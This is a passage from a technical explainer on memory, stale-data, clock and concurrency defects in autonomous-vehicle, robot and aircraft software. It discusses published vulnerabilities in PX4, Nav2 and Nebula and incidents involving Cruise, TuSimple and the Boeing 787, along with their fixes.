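Developers have handled a mismatch between a map's declared and actual sizes in two ways. Nav2, the ROS 2 navigation software for mobile robots, has a check that rejects a map if `data.size() != width * height`, as ROS's *Program Listing for File validate_messages.hpp* shows. An Autoware.Auto developer chose to tolerate the mismatch in GitLab's *Implement NDT Map format validation*. That check takes the smallest of the actual and declared sizes and uses only that much of the map. This prevents the overrun, but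 the car may then drive with part of its map missing and no warning.

### Sizes that wrap around

Nav2's comparison can itself give the wrong result, because the width and height are 32-bit integers and C++ also computes their product in 32 bits. If the true product exceeds 4,294,967,295, the largest value that fits, the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 4,294,967,296.

| Grid | True number of cells | 32-bit result |
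|---|---|---|
| 4,000 × 4,000 | 16,000,000 | 16,000,000 |
| 65,536 × 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 | 0 |
| 70,000 × 70,000 | 4,900,000,000 | 605,032,704 |

The last grid would cover a square 3.5 kilometres wide with 5-centimetre cells. A program that reserves memory for 605,032,704 cells and then fills the map row by row will run past the end of that memory in row 8,643, about an eighth of the way through the map.

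An attacker can declare the 65,536 grid and send no cells. The check accepts the map because the array's length and the wrapped product are both 0. Any later code that relies on the width and height will then read from an empty array.

The fix is to convert one factor to 64 bits before multiplying, as in `uint64_t(width) * height`, because converting the product afterwards doesn't undo the overflow. The program also needs an upper limit on the map's size, because 4.9 billion cells take 4.9 gigabytes even at one byte each.

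Subtraction can also wrap around to a very large number. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54413* (2026) describes a flaw in iso14229, a library for the protocol that workshop equipment uses to diagnose vehicles. The library calculated the length of a security key by subtracting the header's 2 bytes from the length of the message, without first checking that the message was at least 2 bytes long. For a 1-byte message, 1 − 2 in unsigned 16-bit arithmetic gives 65,535, so the library read far past the end of the message and could crash.

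### Message fields used as positions

Nebula's update fixed another defect, this time in the direction that starts each block. Velodyne sensors send it in hundredths of a degree, and the driver looked up the angle in a table of 36,000 entries, one for each hundredth. The field has 16 bits, however, and can hold values up to 65,535. The decoder for the 32-laser model used the raw value as the index:

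```
before:  angle = table[raw_azimuth]
after:   angle = table[raw_azimuth % 36000]     (in outline)
```

A raw value of 40,000 used to make the software read beyond the table. Now the value wraps to 4,000, or 40 degrees, so the access is safe. But wrapping also makes a direction that no working sensor would send look valid, much as the steering limiter turned infinity into a full turn of the wheel. Rejecting the block would be more cautious.

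A driver can also write outside a buffer if it uses an unchecked length as a position. In PX4, the driver for one type of telemetry device read the device's name into a buffer and then wrote a zero byte to mark where the name ended. OSV's *CVE-2026-32705* (2026) explains that the driver took the position of the zero from the length the device reported, without checking it. If the buffer had room for 20 characters and the device reported 200, the zero would land about 180 bytes past the end of the buffer.

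### Copies into a buffer of fixed size

Haque and colleagues catalogue 18 weakness classes. Copying a message into a fixed buffer without a limit has the most supporting vulnerability records, at 71. These records cover robotics, middleware and embedded control as well as cars.

PX4 had a typical example in the code that lists a drone's flight logs. PX4's *MavlinkLogHandler sscanf stack buffer overflow via MAVLink log request* (2026) gives the faulty line, which in shortened form is:

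```
char filepath[60];
sscanf(line, "%u %u %s", &time, &size, filepath);
```

The `%s` copies characters until the next space, with no limit on how many, but the buffer only has room for 59 and the zero byte that ends the text. An attacker with access to the drone's communication link could create deeply nested folders, then request the list of logs. The long path overran the buffer and crashed the communication task, so the drone could no longer send telemetry or receive commands. PX4's developers enlarged the buffer to 256 bytes, limited how many characters the line may copy, and added a check that stops the program from compiling if the buffer size is wrong. The original report included output from a sanitizer, a compiler option that reports memory errors as they happen.

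Software that assembles a message from several pieces needs to check that their combined size fits in the buffer. OSV's *CVE-2026-32707* (2026) reports that a PX4 battery driver joined several frames from the vehicle's internal network into one message without limiting how much it copied, so crafted frames could make it write past the end of the buffer.

Cutting off the excess avoids the overrun but can lose data. Kitware's *Add check on packet size* describes lidar software that silently cropped any packet larger than its buffer, and proposes a warning.

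### Reading from an empty list

A planner might take the first entry in a list sorted by distance as the nearest object. On an empty road the list has no first entry, so calling `objects.front()` has an undefined result. If the list has never contained anything, the program will probably crash. If it contained a cyclist a moment ago, the program may read the cyclist's old entry and brake for someone who has gone, because emptying a C++ vector normally keeps its memory for reuse.

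Checking that a list isn't empty doesn't help if the program then removes entries from it. ROS Index lists such a defect, now fixed, in Nebula, where the driver accessed the last point of a scan without checking again that any points remained. Crafted packets could leave the scan empty, causing the driver to read memory before the start of the buffer.

### Messages that use up the memory

A program can also fail while reserving the memory. Each task keeps its temporary variables in a small region called the *stack*, which may be only a few kilobytes on a drone's processor. According to ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-32708*, one of PX4's network bridges reserved a stack array as long as the incoming message, with no upper limit. An oversized message exhausted the stack and crashed the bridge.

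Larger arrays usually go on the *heap*, which all parts of a process share. Linux often lets processes reserve more heap memory than the computer has. When the memory runs out, Linux ends a process to free some, and that may not be the process that caused the shortage. A huge map sent to one module could therefore cause Linux to shut down another.

### How NaN becomes an array index

Perception software often sorts lidar points into a grid. For the Autoware grid described earlier, which starts 76.8 metres behind the car and has 480 columns of 0.32 metres, the column is

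column = (x + 76.8) / 0.32, without the fraction.

The program then converts the result to an integer, which, as described earlier, gives different results for invalid numbers on different processors.

| x | Column on Intel-type processors | Column on ARM processors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 333 | 333 |
| 100 m | 552 | 552 |
| NaN | −2,147,483,648 | 0 |
| ∞ | −2,147,483,648 | 2,147,483,647 |

Valid columns run from 0 to 479. A program that only rejects columns of 480 or more will accept the large negative number and probably crash when it tries to access that column. Rejecting negative columns as well fixes this on Intel-type processors, but on ARM a NaN still becomes column 0, and the point appears at the far edge of the grid without any error.

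A safer program tests x before the conversion and accepts it only if `x >= -76.8 && x < 76.8`, which is false for NaN. Rounding can still push a point just inside the edge into column 480, so the program should check the column too.

*LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,274 validation checks in Autoware's code. Of these, 1,789 test a range or threshold and 391 test a container, such as whether a list is empty, but only 6 test whether a number is valid. Some of the range checks may also reject NaN, depending on how the programmer wrote them.

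### How NaN breaks a sort

Sorting objects by distance requires a consistent order, and NaN breaks it. Both 30 < NaN and NaN < 30 are false, so a sorting function treats 30 and NaN as equal. It also treats 12 and NaN as equal, although 12 and 30 are not equal to each other. Sorting such a list is undefined behavior in C++.

Often the list ends up in the wrong order. Insertion sort, a simple method, moves each entry forward while it is smaller than the one before it. Given the distances 8, 30, NaN and 12, it leaves them as they are, because 12 < NaN is false. A planner that takes the first two entries as the nearest objects will then miss a cyclist at 12 metres.

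Sorting can also access memory past the end of the array. Suppose the programmer writes the comparison as `!(a >= b)`, which equals `a < b` for real numbers but is true whenever either value is NaN. GNU's C++ library sorts longer lists by picking one entry, the pivot, and stepping through the list while entries come before it. The loop doesn't check for the end of the list, because with a consistent order some entry always stops it. If the pivot is NaN, every entry counts as coming before it, so the loop continues past the end of the array. The library uses this method only for lists of more than 16 entries, so a test with a few objects won't reveal the defect.

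Removing entries with a NaN distance before sorting prevents both problems, but those objects may be real, so the planner should keep them in a separate list and treat their distance as unknown.

### An extreme number that stopped a robot

Because of a flaw in Nav2's localisation module, a number can cause a memory error even if it isn't NaN. The module keeps many guesses of the robot's position and groups similar ones into clusters. An operator or another program can send the module a starting position and its covariance.

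According to NVD's *CVE-2026-26011 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, a single message with extreme covariance values could make the module write to `clusters[-1]`, just before the array. The only protection was an `assert`, a check that programmers use during development. In outline:

```
assert(index >= 0);        // missing from release builds
update(clusters[index]);
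```

The compiler leaves such checks out of release builds, so robots running those builds had no protection. At a minimum, the message stopped localisation and all navigation.

INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38922* (2024) traces an earlier overflow in the same module to a crafted message on the same channel. In a GitHub bug report about an overflow in this module, a participant suggested checking that the received position lies within the map. That check would not stop the 2026 message, whose harmful values were in the covariance. A test for NaN and infinity, which Nav2 lists among its message checks, would not stop it either if the extreme values were finite. An index check that stays in the release build would stop the write, whichever field caused it.

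## Why do vehicles act on old data?

Every measurement is slightly old by the time a vehicle acts on it. A lidar that turns ten times a second takes a tenth of a second to complete a scan, and the modules that process the scan add further delay. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, a motorway speed, covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second, so a stopped lorry measured at 60 metres is 57 metres away by then.

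| Age of the data | Car's travel at 30 m/s | Cyclist's sideways movement at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 0.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 60 m | 2 m |

Software can correct for a short, known delay, as Autoware's tracker does when it updates each object's position. Over longer delays the estimate gets worse, because the cyclist may brake or turn. *Stale data* are too old to describe the present situation, but the software still uses them as if they were current. The usual protection is an age check:

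```
age = time_now - message.timestamp
if (age > limit)
    reject
```

Stale data get past this protection when software never checks the age or responds wrongly to a failed check. They also get past it when the software checks correctly but a faulty clock makes the calculated age wrong.

### A parked van and a crashed detector

The callback that receives a ROS 2 message often just stores its content in a variable, which the planner reads each time it runs. If the sender crashes, no more messages arrive, so the callback doesn't run and the variable keeps its last value. Suppose a car is waiting 12 metres behind a parked van. The table shows the stored data if the detector keeps working and if it crashes just after 10.1 seconds.

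| Time | Detector working | Detector crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 s | 12 m, stamped 10.1 | 12 m, stamped 10.1 |
| 10.2 s | 12 m, stamped 10.2 | 12 m, stamped 10.1 |
| 15.0 s | 12 m, stamped 15.0 | 12 m, stamped 10.1 |

The distances are identical, and only the timestamps show that the sender has stopped sending. Haque and colleagues note that the alternative to checking timestamps is a liveness check, in which the middleware reports that a sender has stopped. But a liveness check can miss a module that is running but no longer doing its job, because the middleware can send the "still alive" signal automatically on the module's behalf and may keep doing so while the module's own code is stuck.

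An age check also has to run on a timer. If the programmer puts it in the callback, it runs only when a message arrives, so it never runs once the sender stops sending. According to ROS 2's change log, the ROS driver for Velodyne lidars once had this flaw. It published health diagnostics only when a packet arrived, so a dead sensor produced none. A contributor added a periodic update that reports when no data are coming in.

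### Messages that wait in a queue

Data can also be stale when every module is running and messages arrive on schedule. Suppose a detector sends 10 messages a second, but on a crowded street the planner needs 0.125 seconds for each and can handle only 8. The other 2 wait in a queue, which fills in about 5 seconds if it has room for 10 messages. From then on, the middleware discards the oldest message whenever a new one arrives, and the planner takes the oldest of those that remain.

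The planner starts work on a message that arrived nearly a second earlier. By the time it finishes, the data are just over a second old, and a car at 30 metres per second has travelled more than 30 metres. The delay doesn't shrink until the load drops. A monitor can detect the delay from the messages' timestamps, but one that checks only whether messages are still arriving will find nothing wrong, because they arrive every tenth of a second.

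If the queue had room for only one message, it would always hold the newest, which would be at most a tenth of a second old when the planner took it. This works for a list of nearby objects, where each message replaces the previous one. It would cause errors in data that the receiver must add up, such as wheel rotations since the last message, because the rotations in any discarded message would be missing from the total.

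### A current timestamp on an old observation

A new message can contain old data, because its timestamp may record when a module sent it rather than when the sensors last observed the objects in it. For example, when a van hides a cyclist, the tracker keeps estimating the cyclist's position, since the cyclist is probably still there. Each new object list includes the cyclist and has a current timestamp, so a check on the message's age accepts it even if the sensors last observed the cyclist several seconds earlier. The planner also needs the time of that last observation to judge how old the cyclist's data is.

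A 2023 collision in San Francisco shows a related problem. On 23 March, a driverless car from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus. The crash caused moderate damage to the car and no injuries, according to Claims Journal (2023). Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, gives the sequence:

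1. The software detected both the front and rear sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section completely hid the front section.
3. The bus slowed down.
4. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.
5. The car began braking too late.

Cruise attributed the crash to a faulty prediction of how articulated vehicles move. The software relied on an expectation about a part of the bus that it could no longer detect, while the part directly ahead was slowing down. The recall report mentions neither a late message nor a clock fault, so the error did not come from a stale message, and checking message ages would not have prevented it. Cruise introduced the flaw in a release on 12 January. It updated its vehicles two days after the crash and recalled the software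 in 300 of them.

### An age check that deleted the wrong data

Autoware once had an age check that detected old traffic-light data but deleted the current data instead. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, quote the fix, one of 1,331 they studied in Apollo and Autoware.

The code combines two sources of information about traffic lights. One is the car's own perception. The other is external, such as a radio message from equipment at the junction. When the perception data are too old compared with a newly arrived message, the code should delete them. In outline:

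```
if (msg.stamp - latest_perception.stamp > tolerance)
    before:  latest_external.signals.clear()
    after:   latest_perception.signals.clear()
```

Suppose the tolerance is 1 second. The camera module last reported green at 10.0 seconds and then stopped working. An external message at 12.0 seconds reports red. The difference is 2 seconds, so the condition is true in both versions.

| Source | Before the fix | After the fix |
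|---|---|---|
| Perception, 10.0 s: green | Kept | Deleted |
| External, 12.0 s: red | Deleted | Kept |
| Remaining signal | Green, 2 seconds old | Red, current |

While both sources worked, the condition was false and the two versions behaved identically. The defect took effect only after perception had fallen behind, when the car most needed the other source. The program didn't crash, and a test that verified only the age calculation would have passed. A test could catch the defect only by stopping the perception messages and then checking which signal remained.

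The check compares two message timestamps and doesn't use the current time. If the external messages stop as well, nothing triggers the comparison, and the old green signal can stay in memory indefinitely unless another check removes it. Chen and colleagues classify the repair as "environmental adaptability", a category that also covers weather and lighting, so anyone counting stale-data defects by category name would miss it.

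### A steering command from two and a half minutes earlier

On 6 April 2022, a self-driving truck from the company TuSimple was travelling along Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona. When the safety driver and engineer on board tried to switch on the automated system, the truck suddenly turned left, cut across the highway and hit a concrete barrier.

The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) describes an internal company report on the accident's cause. According to the report, someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and the system executed a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and should have been erased. At 65 miles per hour, the speed the article gives, a truck travels about 4.4 kilometres in that time.

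TuSimple blamed the people in the cab. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes the company's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. TuSimple said the computer had not been initialised and nobody should have tried to activate the system, and it called the event "a failed attempt to engage the system as a result of human error". The safety driver took over the steering in time to limit the damage to a scuffed tyre and a radar unit, and nobody was hurt.

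Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University objected that the automated system had turned the wheel. They told The Wall Street Journal that common safeguards would have prevented the crash:

- The system should not let a driver engage it while it isn't working properly.
- The truck should not respond to commands that are even a couple of hundredths of a second old.
- The system should never allow such a sharp turn at 65 miles per hour.

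The two accounts largely agree on the events but differ on who was responsible. A mistake in the cab can explain why the system was in the wrong state, but not why the old command was still in memory or why the truck acted on it. According to the company's own internal report, the command should have been erased. People will sometimes skip a step in a start-up procedure, and any one of the three safeguards would have made that mistake harmless. The researchers' objection is therefore convincing, although their age limit wouldn't suit every vehicle. Autoware's controller, for example, sends a new command only every 0.03 seconds by default.

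TuSimple grounded its fleet, commissioned a review and changed the software so that a driver can't engage it unless it is fully functional, which addresses the first safeguard. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the company also added an age limit for commands. TuSimple (2023) announced in March that the federal truck-safety agency had closed its investigation without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one.

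TuSimple's code is private, but a few lines are enough to produce the same behaviour:

```
when a command arrives:    last_command = command
every 0.03 seconds:        if (engaged) steer(last_command)
```

When a driver takes over, `engaged` becomes false and the program stops steering, but `last_command` keeps its value. If the planner isn't running when the driver switches the system back on, the program steers with the last command the planner sent before the takeover. Erasing the command at each takeover would prevent this. So would checking the command's age before steering, even if another part of the program failed to erase it.

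Restarting the control module doesn't always clear old data. Some middleware channels, including an optional type in ROS 2, store the last message and deliver it to any module that starts later. This is useful for a map, which a module may need long after another module published it, but on a steering channel it could give a newly started controller an old command.

### Clocks that jump or disagree

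An age check compares two clock readings, often from different computers. Computers usually have two kinds of clock. The *system clock* gives the date and time, and software corrects it using GPS or a network, which can make it jump forwards or backwards. A *monotonic clock* counts from an arbitrary point, usually when the computer starts, and never runs backwards. Its readings can't be compared with those from another computer's monotonic clock, so messages between computers normally contain system time.

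This table applies an age limit of 0.5 seconds to messages with various clock faults.

| Fault | True age | Calculated age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's clock 0.3 s ahead | 0.7 s | 0.4 s | Accepts stale data |
| Sender's clock 0.6 s behind | 0.05 s | 0.65 s | Rejects fresh data |
| Sender's clock reset to the year 2000 | 0.05 s | over 26 years | Rejects everything |
| Receiver's clock reset to the year 2000 | 5 s | minus 26 years | Accepts everything |
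| Receiver's clock set back 10 s after the message arrives | 0.1 s | −9.9 s | Accepts the message for about 10 s too long |

The checks in the last two rows have the same flaw. A message with a timestamp in the future has a negative age, which is never greater than the limit. The message therefore passes the check until the clock is past its timestamp by more than the limit.

New messages would normally replace the old one before this mattered. But many receivers also discard any message with an earlier timestamp than the last one they accepted, because networks sometimes deliver messages out of order. Suppose the sender and receiver share a system clock, and it jumps back 10 seconds. For the next 10 seconds, every new message has an earlier timestamp than the last one before the jump, so the receiver discards it. The old message still passes the age check, so the car acts on that single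 message for 10 seconds even though the sender is working normally.

A safer version sets a limit on both sides:

```
if (age >= -0.02 && age <= 0.5)
    use the message
else
    reject it and report the age
```

The small negative allowance covers slight differences between clocks. This version still can't detect when a sender's clock runs 0.3 seconds ahead, because a calculated age of 0.4 seconds looks normal.

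According to Velodyne's manual for its HDL-32E lidar, without GPS the sensor's clock starts at midnight on 1 January 2000 and drifts by about 5 seconds a day. Even if a technician set the clock correctly, it would be off by 0.5 seconds in less than two and a half hours.

Clock jumps also corrupt speeds, which the tracker calculates by dividing a distance by the time between two scans. Suppose a cyclist moves 0.1 metres in 0.1 seconds, a speed of 1 metre per second. If the clock jumps back 0.05 seconds between the scans, the calculated speed is 2 metres per second. A jump of 0.1 seconds makes the divisor zero and the speed infinite. After a jump of 0.3 seconds, the time difference is −0.2 seconds, and the cyclist seems to move in the opposite direction at 0.5 metres per second. A monotonic clock avoids this if both readings come from the same computer.

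Clocks that disagree can also put correct measurements in the wrong place. Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual* describes how software uses timestamps to match each laser measurement with the vehicle's position and orientation at that moment. If a car is turning at 20 degrees per second and the two clocks differ by 0.1 seconds, the software uses an orientation that is 2 degrees wrong. At 30 metres, this shifts a cyclist's calculated position sideways by about a metre, which can be enough to move it into or out of the car's lane.

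### Lidar timestamps that restart every hour

According to the *VLP-32C User Manual*, the timestamp in a Velodyne packet counts microseconds since the start of the hour, from 0 to 3,599,999,999, and then returns to 0. It doesn't include the date or the hour. The field has 32 bits, which is only enough to count microseconds for about 72 minutes.

The driver therefore has to take the hour from the computer's clock, and the result can be wrong when the hour changes. Suppose the lidar measures a point at 13:59:59.98 and the driver processes it 0.03 seconds later, at 14:00:00.01. The packet contains only the 59 minutes and 59.98 seconds, and the hour on the computer's clock is now 14. A simple driver combines them into 14:59:59.98, almost an hour in the future, and a one-sided age check will accept that point for the next hour.

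ROS's *Function resolveHourAmbiguity* states that small differences between the clocks can produce the wrong hour. The code in ROS's *Program Listing for File time_conversion.hpp* (2019) corrects this by comparing the combined time with the computer's clock. If they differ by more than half an hour, it adds or subtracts an hour. In the example, it would restore 13:59:59.98.

The listed code itself appears to contain an error. It passes the corrected time to ROS 2 as a single number of seconds, but ROS 2 treats a single number as nanoseconds. The resulting time would be less than two seconds after the start of 1970, so an age check would reject good data as more than 50 years old. The error would affect only packets that need the correction, so a test could reveal it only if run near the change of hour.

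Even without the slip, the method requires the clocks to agree within half an hour. A lidar without GPS uses its own count. If that count starts at zero when the lidar powers up, the result depends on when someone switches the lidar on.

| Switched on at | Time from the driver | Error | One-sided age check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | 14:00 | 20 minutes in the past | Rejects fresh data |
| 14:40 | 15:00 | 20 minutes in the future | Accepts data for 20 minutes |

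According to ROS's *velodyne driver*, the driver uses the computer's local time by default and should use the lidar's time only with a GPS receiver attached. The default avoids the missing-hour problem. But if packets are timestamped when they reach the computer, the timestamp is later than the measurement and doesn't show how long the packet was delayed.

### Counters that run out

Small processors often measure time with a 32-bit counter of milliseconds since start-up. The counter reaches its maximum value, 4,294,967,295, after 49.7 days and then returns to zero. If a message has the timestamp 4,294,967,000 and the receiver checks it 400 milliseconds later, the counter will have wrapped and will read 104.

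If the program converts both values to 64-bit signed integers before subtracting, the age is 104 − 4,294,967,000, or −4,294,966,896 milliseconds. An age limit of 500 milliseconds will never reject this message, because the counter wraps every 49.7 days and can exceed the timestamp by at most 295 milliseconds before it does.

Subtracting in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic gives the right answer, 400, because the subtraction also wraps. The same wrapping caused the out-of-bounds read in the vehicle-diagnosis library iso14229, but here it helps as long as the timestamp isn't in the future. If the sender's clock is 5 milliseconds ahead and the message arrives immediately, the true difference is −5, but the result is 4,294,967,291, so the receiver rejects a fresh message as almost 50 days old.

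A counter can also cause errors shortly before it wraps. Some programs calculate when a message expires and then test whether that time has passed. For the message above, 4,294,967,000 + 500 wraps to 204. Ten milliseconds after the message was sent, the counter reads 4,294,967,010, which is greater than 204, so the program treats the message as expired.

Certified aircraft have had such faults. According to a 2015 directive on the Department of Transportation's website, a Boeing 787 could lose all alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous operation because a software counter in its generator controls would overflow. The period matches a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 248.6 days.

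### The Boeing 787's 51 days

Five years later, the same aircraft model had a problem with the age check itself. After 51 days of continuous power, the function that detects stale data could stop working on the network that carries flight data such as airspeed, altitude and engine readings. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), an order from the US aviation regulator, therefore required operators of all Boeing 787s to switch the electrical power off and on repeatedly.

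If a network switch also failed, this could make old data appear valid. The directive lists the possible effects as misleading altitude or attitude (the aircraft's tilt) on both pilots' displays, and misleading airspeed with no failure message and no stall or overspeed warning. The FAA considered the risk urgent enough to issue the rule before inviting public comment. It estimated that each power cycle would take an hour of work and cost $85 per aircraft. The directive doesn't report an accident or give the technical cause.

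IOActive's *A Reverse Engineer's Perspective on the Boeing 787 '51 days' Airworthiness Directive* (2020) proposes that a timestamp wrapped. Important messages on this network contain a 6-byte timestamp with 47 usable bits. A 47-bit counter would wrap after 51 days if it ran at about 32 megahertz. A nearby component runs at 33 megahertz, a rate at which the counter would wrap after 49.4 days. The researcher warns that the theory is just as likely to be wrong as right.

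The article also explains how the network handles computers whose clocks disagree. Each computer stamps messages with its own clock, and a central function regularly measures the differences and sends every receiver a table of corrections. The receiver then has four possible responses:

| Calculated age | What the receiver does |
|---|---|
| Within the limit | Accepts the message |
| Over the limit | Discards the message |
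| Unknown, because the table is missing | Accepts the message and marks its age as unverified |
| Impossible, such as arrival before sending | Accepts the message and treats its age as unknown |

If this account is right, a wrapped timestamp would fall into the last row, and the network would pass on old messages that it should discard. Accepting these messages keeps data flowing during a clock fault, but it relies on a later function to detect that their age is unverified.

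A normal test drive or flight is too short to reveal a fault that takes 51 days to appear, but developers can start the counter close to its maximum so that it wraps during the test. Linux does this with one of its internal counters, which wraps five minutes after the computer starts.

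## What goes wrong when two parts of the program change shared data at once?

A module can act on wrong data when one callback changes the module's stored data while another callback is using it, even if messages arrive on time with valid numbers and correct timestamps. Driving software keeps a lot of data that changes many times a second.

| Data | What changes it | What reads it |
|---|---|---|
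| Tracked objects | New detections, and a clean-up that deletes objects not seen recently | Prediction and planning |
| Trajectory | The planner, each time it finds a new path | The controller |
| Pose (the car's position and orientation) | Localisation | Nearly every module |
| Driving mode, such as manual, automated or emergency stop | The driver and safety monitors | The controller and the command gate |

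Modules in separate processes normally each receive their own copy of a message, so most conflicts arise inside a single module. Modules in the same process may also share memory, because ROS 2 can give them a message's location in memory instead of a copy.

### Threads that the source code doesn't show

In most C++ programs, a programmer who wants two functions to run at the same time writes a line that starts a thread. ROS 2 modules often contain no such line. This outline, based on an example by Haque and colleagues, looks like code that runs one step at a time:

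```
when a position message arrives:   pose = message.pose
every 0.03 seconds:                send(steering_angle(pose))
```

Whether the callbacks can overlap also depends on settings outside these lines. These are the number of threads in the *executor*, the component that runs callbacks, and the *callback group* the programmer assigns to each callback. According to ROS 2's *Using Callback Groups*, a "mutually exclusive" group runs one of its callbacks at a time, while a "reentrant" group has no restriction. Callbacks in different groups can always overlap. A callback with no assigned group joins the module's default group, which is mutually exclusive.

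| Executor | All callbacks in the default group | Different groups, or one reentrant group |
|---|---|---|
| One thread | One at a time | One at a time |
| Several threads | One at a time | May overlap |

ROS 2's *Class CallbackGroup* specifies that a callback in a reentrant group must be able to run at the same time as itself. If two position messages arrive close together, two threads may process them at once. The thread with the older message may finish last and overwrite the newer position.

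The default group prevents such conflicts, but one long callback then delays all the others. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) therefore advises developers of performance-critical software to spread callbacks over several groups or use reentrant ones. In an example from Autoware's *Task scheduling*, a localisation module matches lidar scans to a map, and separate groups let it accept a new starting position while a slow match is still running. Autoware tells programmers to protect any data that callbacks in different groups share, but a programmer who splits a group for speed must first find all of that data.

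The number of threads can change without anyone editing the C++ code. Autoware's build file sets the executor for a module that runs on its own. If a launch file (a list of modules to start) loads the module into a shared process, that process's executor overrides the build setting. `component_container` uses one thread, and `component_container_mt` uses several. Adding `_mt` to a launch file can therefore introduce a conflict that was impossible before, while tests that start the module on its own still pass.

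Grouping callbacks too strictly can make a module hang. In a ROS 2 demonstration, a timer callback sends a request to another module and waits for the reply. The callback that handles the reply is in the same mutually exclusive group, so it can't start until the timer callback finishes. Each waits for the other, which is called a *deadlock*. The demonstration program sent one request and then did nothing until someone stopped it.

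### Data races and race conditions

A *data race* occurs when two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes to it. C++ leaves the result undefined. The two-line steering outline contains a data race if its callbacks can overlap.

A race condition is a broader problem in which the result depends on the order of events, and it can occur even with one thread. Suppose a module is busy when a request to engage automated driving arrives, followed 10 milliseconds later by a request to stop. Each request has its own callback that sets the driving mode, and both callbacks are now waiting.

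| Order in which the callbacks run | Final mode |
|---|---|
| Engage, then stop | Stopped |
| Stop, then engage | Driving |

The executor may run the two callbacks in either order. According to the ROS 2 project, when callbacks take longer than the interval between messages, the standard executors take the waiting channels in turn instead of handling messages in the order they arrived. *A first look at ROS 2 applications written in asynchronous Rust* (2025) adds that callbacks of the same type used to run in the order the program registered them, but the order has been unpredictable since the Jazzy release. The two callbacks never access the mode at the same time, so there is no data race, and a tool that looks only for data races would find nothing.

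### A pose that is half old and half new

Suppose a car is driving north-east at 28 metres per second. The software stores its position as metres east and north of a fixed point, and a new position arrives every 0.02 seconds. Each number grows by about 0.4 between updates. The processor copies the two numbers one after another, even though the line `pose = message.pose` looks like a single step.

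| Step | Position callback | Steering callback | Stored position (east, north) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has not started | Has not started | 100.0, 100.0 |
| 2 | Writes the new east value | | 100.4, 100.0 |
| 3 | | Reads both values | 100.4, 100.0 |
| 4 | Writes the new north value | | 100.4, 100.4 |

The steering callback has read a position about 0.3 metres to the right of the car's path, where the car has never been. This error, called a *torn read*, is silent because both numbers are finite and plausible. They will even pass an age check if the processor copied the timestamp first. Haque and colleagues warn that the resulting steering command looks like any valid one, and that an attacker who controls how often messages arrive can influence when the callbacks run.

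An error of 0.3 metres that lasts for one steering step has little effect on a heavy car. A torn read does more harm when the stored numbers change a lot at once, for instance when localisation corrects a large error. It can also do more harm when it affects orientation, which ROS 2 stores as four numbers. Reversing all four signs leaves the orientation unchanged. On flat ground, only two of the numbers, z and w, can be nonzero. For a car facing north, z and w are both 0.71 or both −0.71. If the localisation software switches from one form to the other between messages, a torn read can combine a z of −0.71 with a w of 0.71, which describes a car facing south.

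### An object deleted between matching and updating

Suppose a van has hidden the cyclist for almost a second, and the tracker deletes any object it hasn't detected for a full second. The deletion runs on a timer, in a different callback group from the code that handles new detections. The cyclist reappears just before the second is over.

| Step | Detection callback | Clean-up callback | Tracked objects |
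|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches the new detection to entry 1 | | 0: car, 1: cyclist, 2: pedestrian |
| 2 | | Deletes the cyclist | 0: car, 1: pedestrian |
| 3 | Writes the detected position to entry 1 | | 0: car, 1: pedestrian, at the cyclist's position |

This is also a silent failure. The cyclist is missing from the list, and the pedestrian seems to have jumped across the road. Later scans will probably correct the positions, but the tracker has to estimate the cyclist's velocity again from scratch. If the tracker had stored the cyclist's memory address instead of a place in the list, step 3 would write to memory that the clean-up had released. The module might then crash, or overwrite whatever the program has since stored there.

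Preventing the two callbacks from touching the list at the same moment wouldn't solve this, because the clean-up could still run between the match and the update. *VeriFix* (2025) calls this kind of fault an *atomicity violation*. The programmer meant a stretch of code to run as an indivisible unit, but another thread accesses the data partway through. Repairs often miss part of the problem. For example, a fix to the download program Aget put a lock around one piece of code, but another piece that changed the same data didn't use that lock, so the fault remained.

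Haque and colleagues have a separate class for checks that are out of date by the time the program relies on them. Such a check can defeat one of the remedies for old steering commands, which is to erase the stored command whenever the driver takes over:

1. A new command arrives, and its callback checks that automated driving is on.
2. The driver takes over. Another callback switches automated driving off and erases the stored command.
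3. The command callback, which has already made its check, stores the new command.

The command then stays in memory until someone switches automated driving back on, so the program still needs an age check.

### A trajectory replaced while the controller reads it

A controller may step through the waypoints of a trajectory to find where the car must stop. Suppose the stored trajectory has 80 waypoints and passes a parked van without stopping. The planner then detects an oncoming car and sends a trajectory of 21 waypoints that ends in a stop behind the van.

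| Step | Controller | Callback that receives trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks waypoints 0 to 30 and finds no stop | |
| 2 | | Stores the new trajectory, which has waypoints 0 to 20 and stops at the last |
| 3 | Moves on to waypoint 31 | |

The new trajectory has no waypoint 31, and what happens next depends on how the programmer wrote the loop and where the program stores the new list.

| Situation | Result | Type of failure |
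|---|---|---|
| The loop rereads the length at each step | The loop ends without finding the stop, so the car doesn't brake | Silent |
| The loop uses the old length, and the new list reuses the old memory | The controller reads leftover waypoints from the old trajectory | Silent |
| The loop uses the old length, and the program has released the old memory | The controller reads released memory | Crash or silent |

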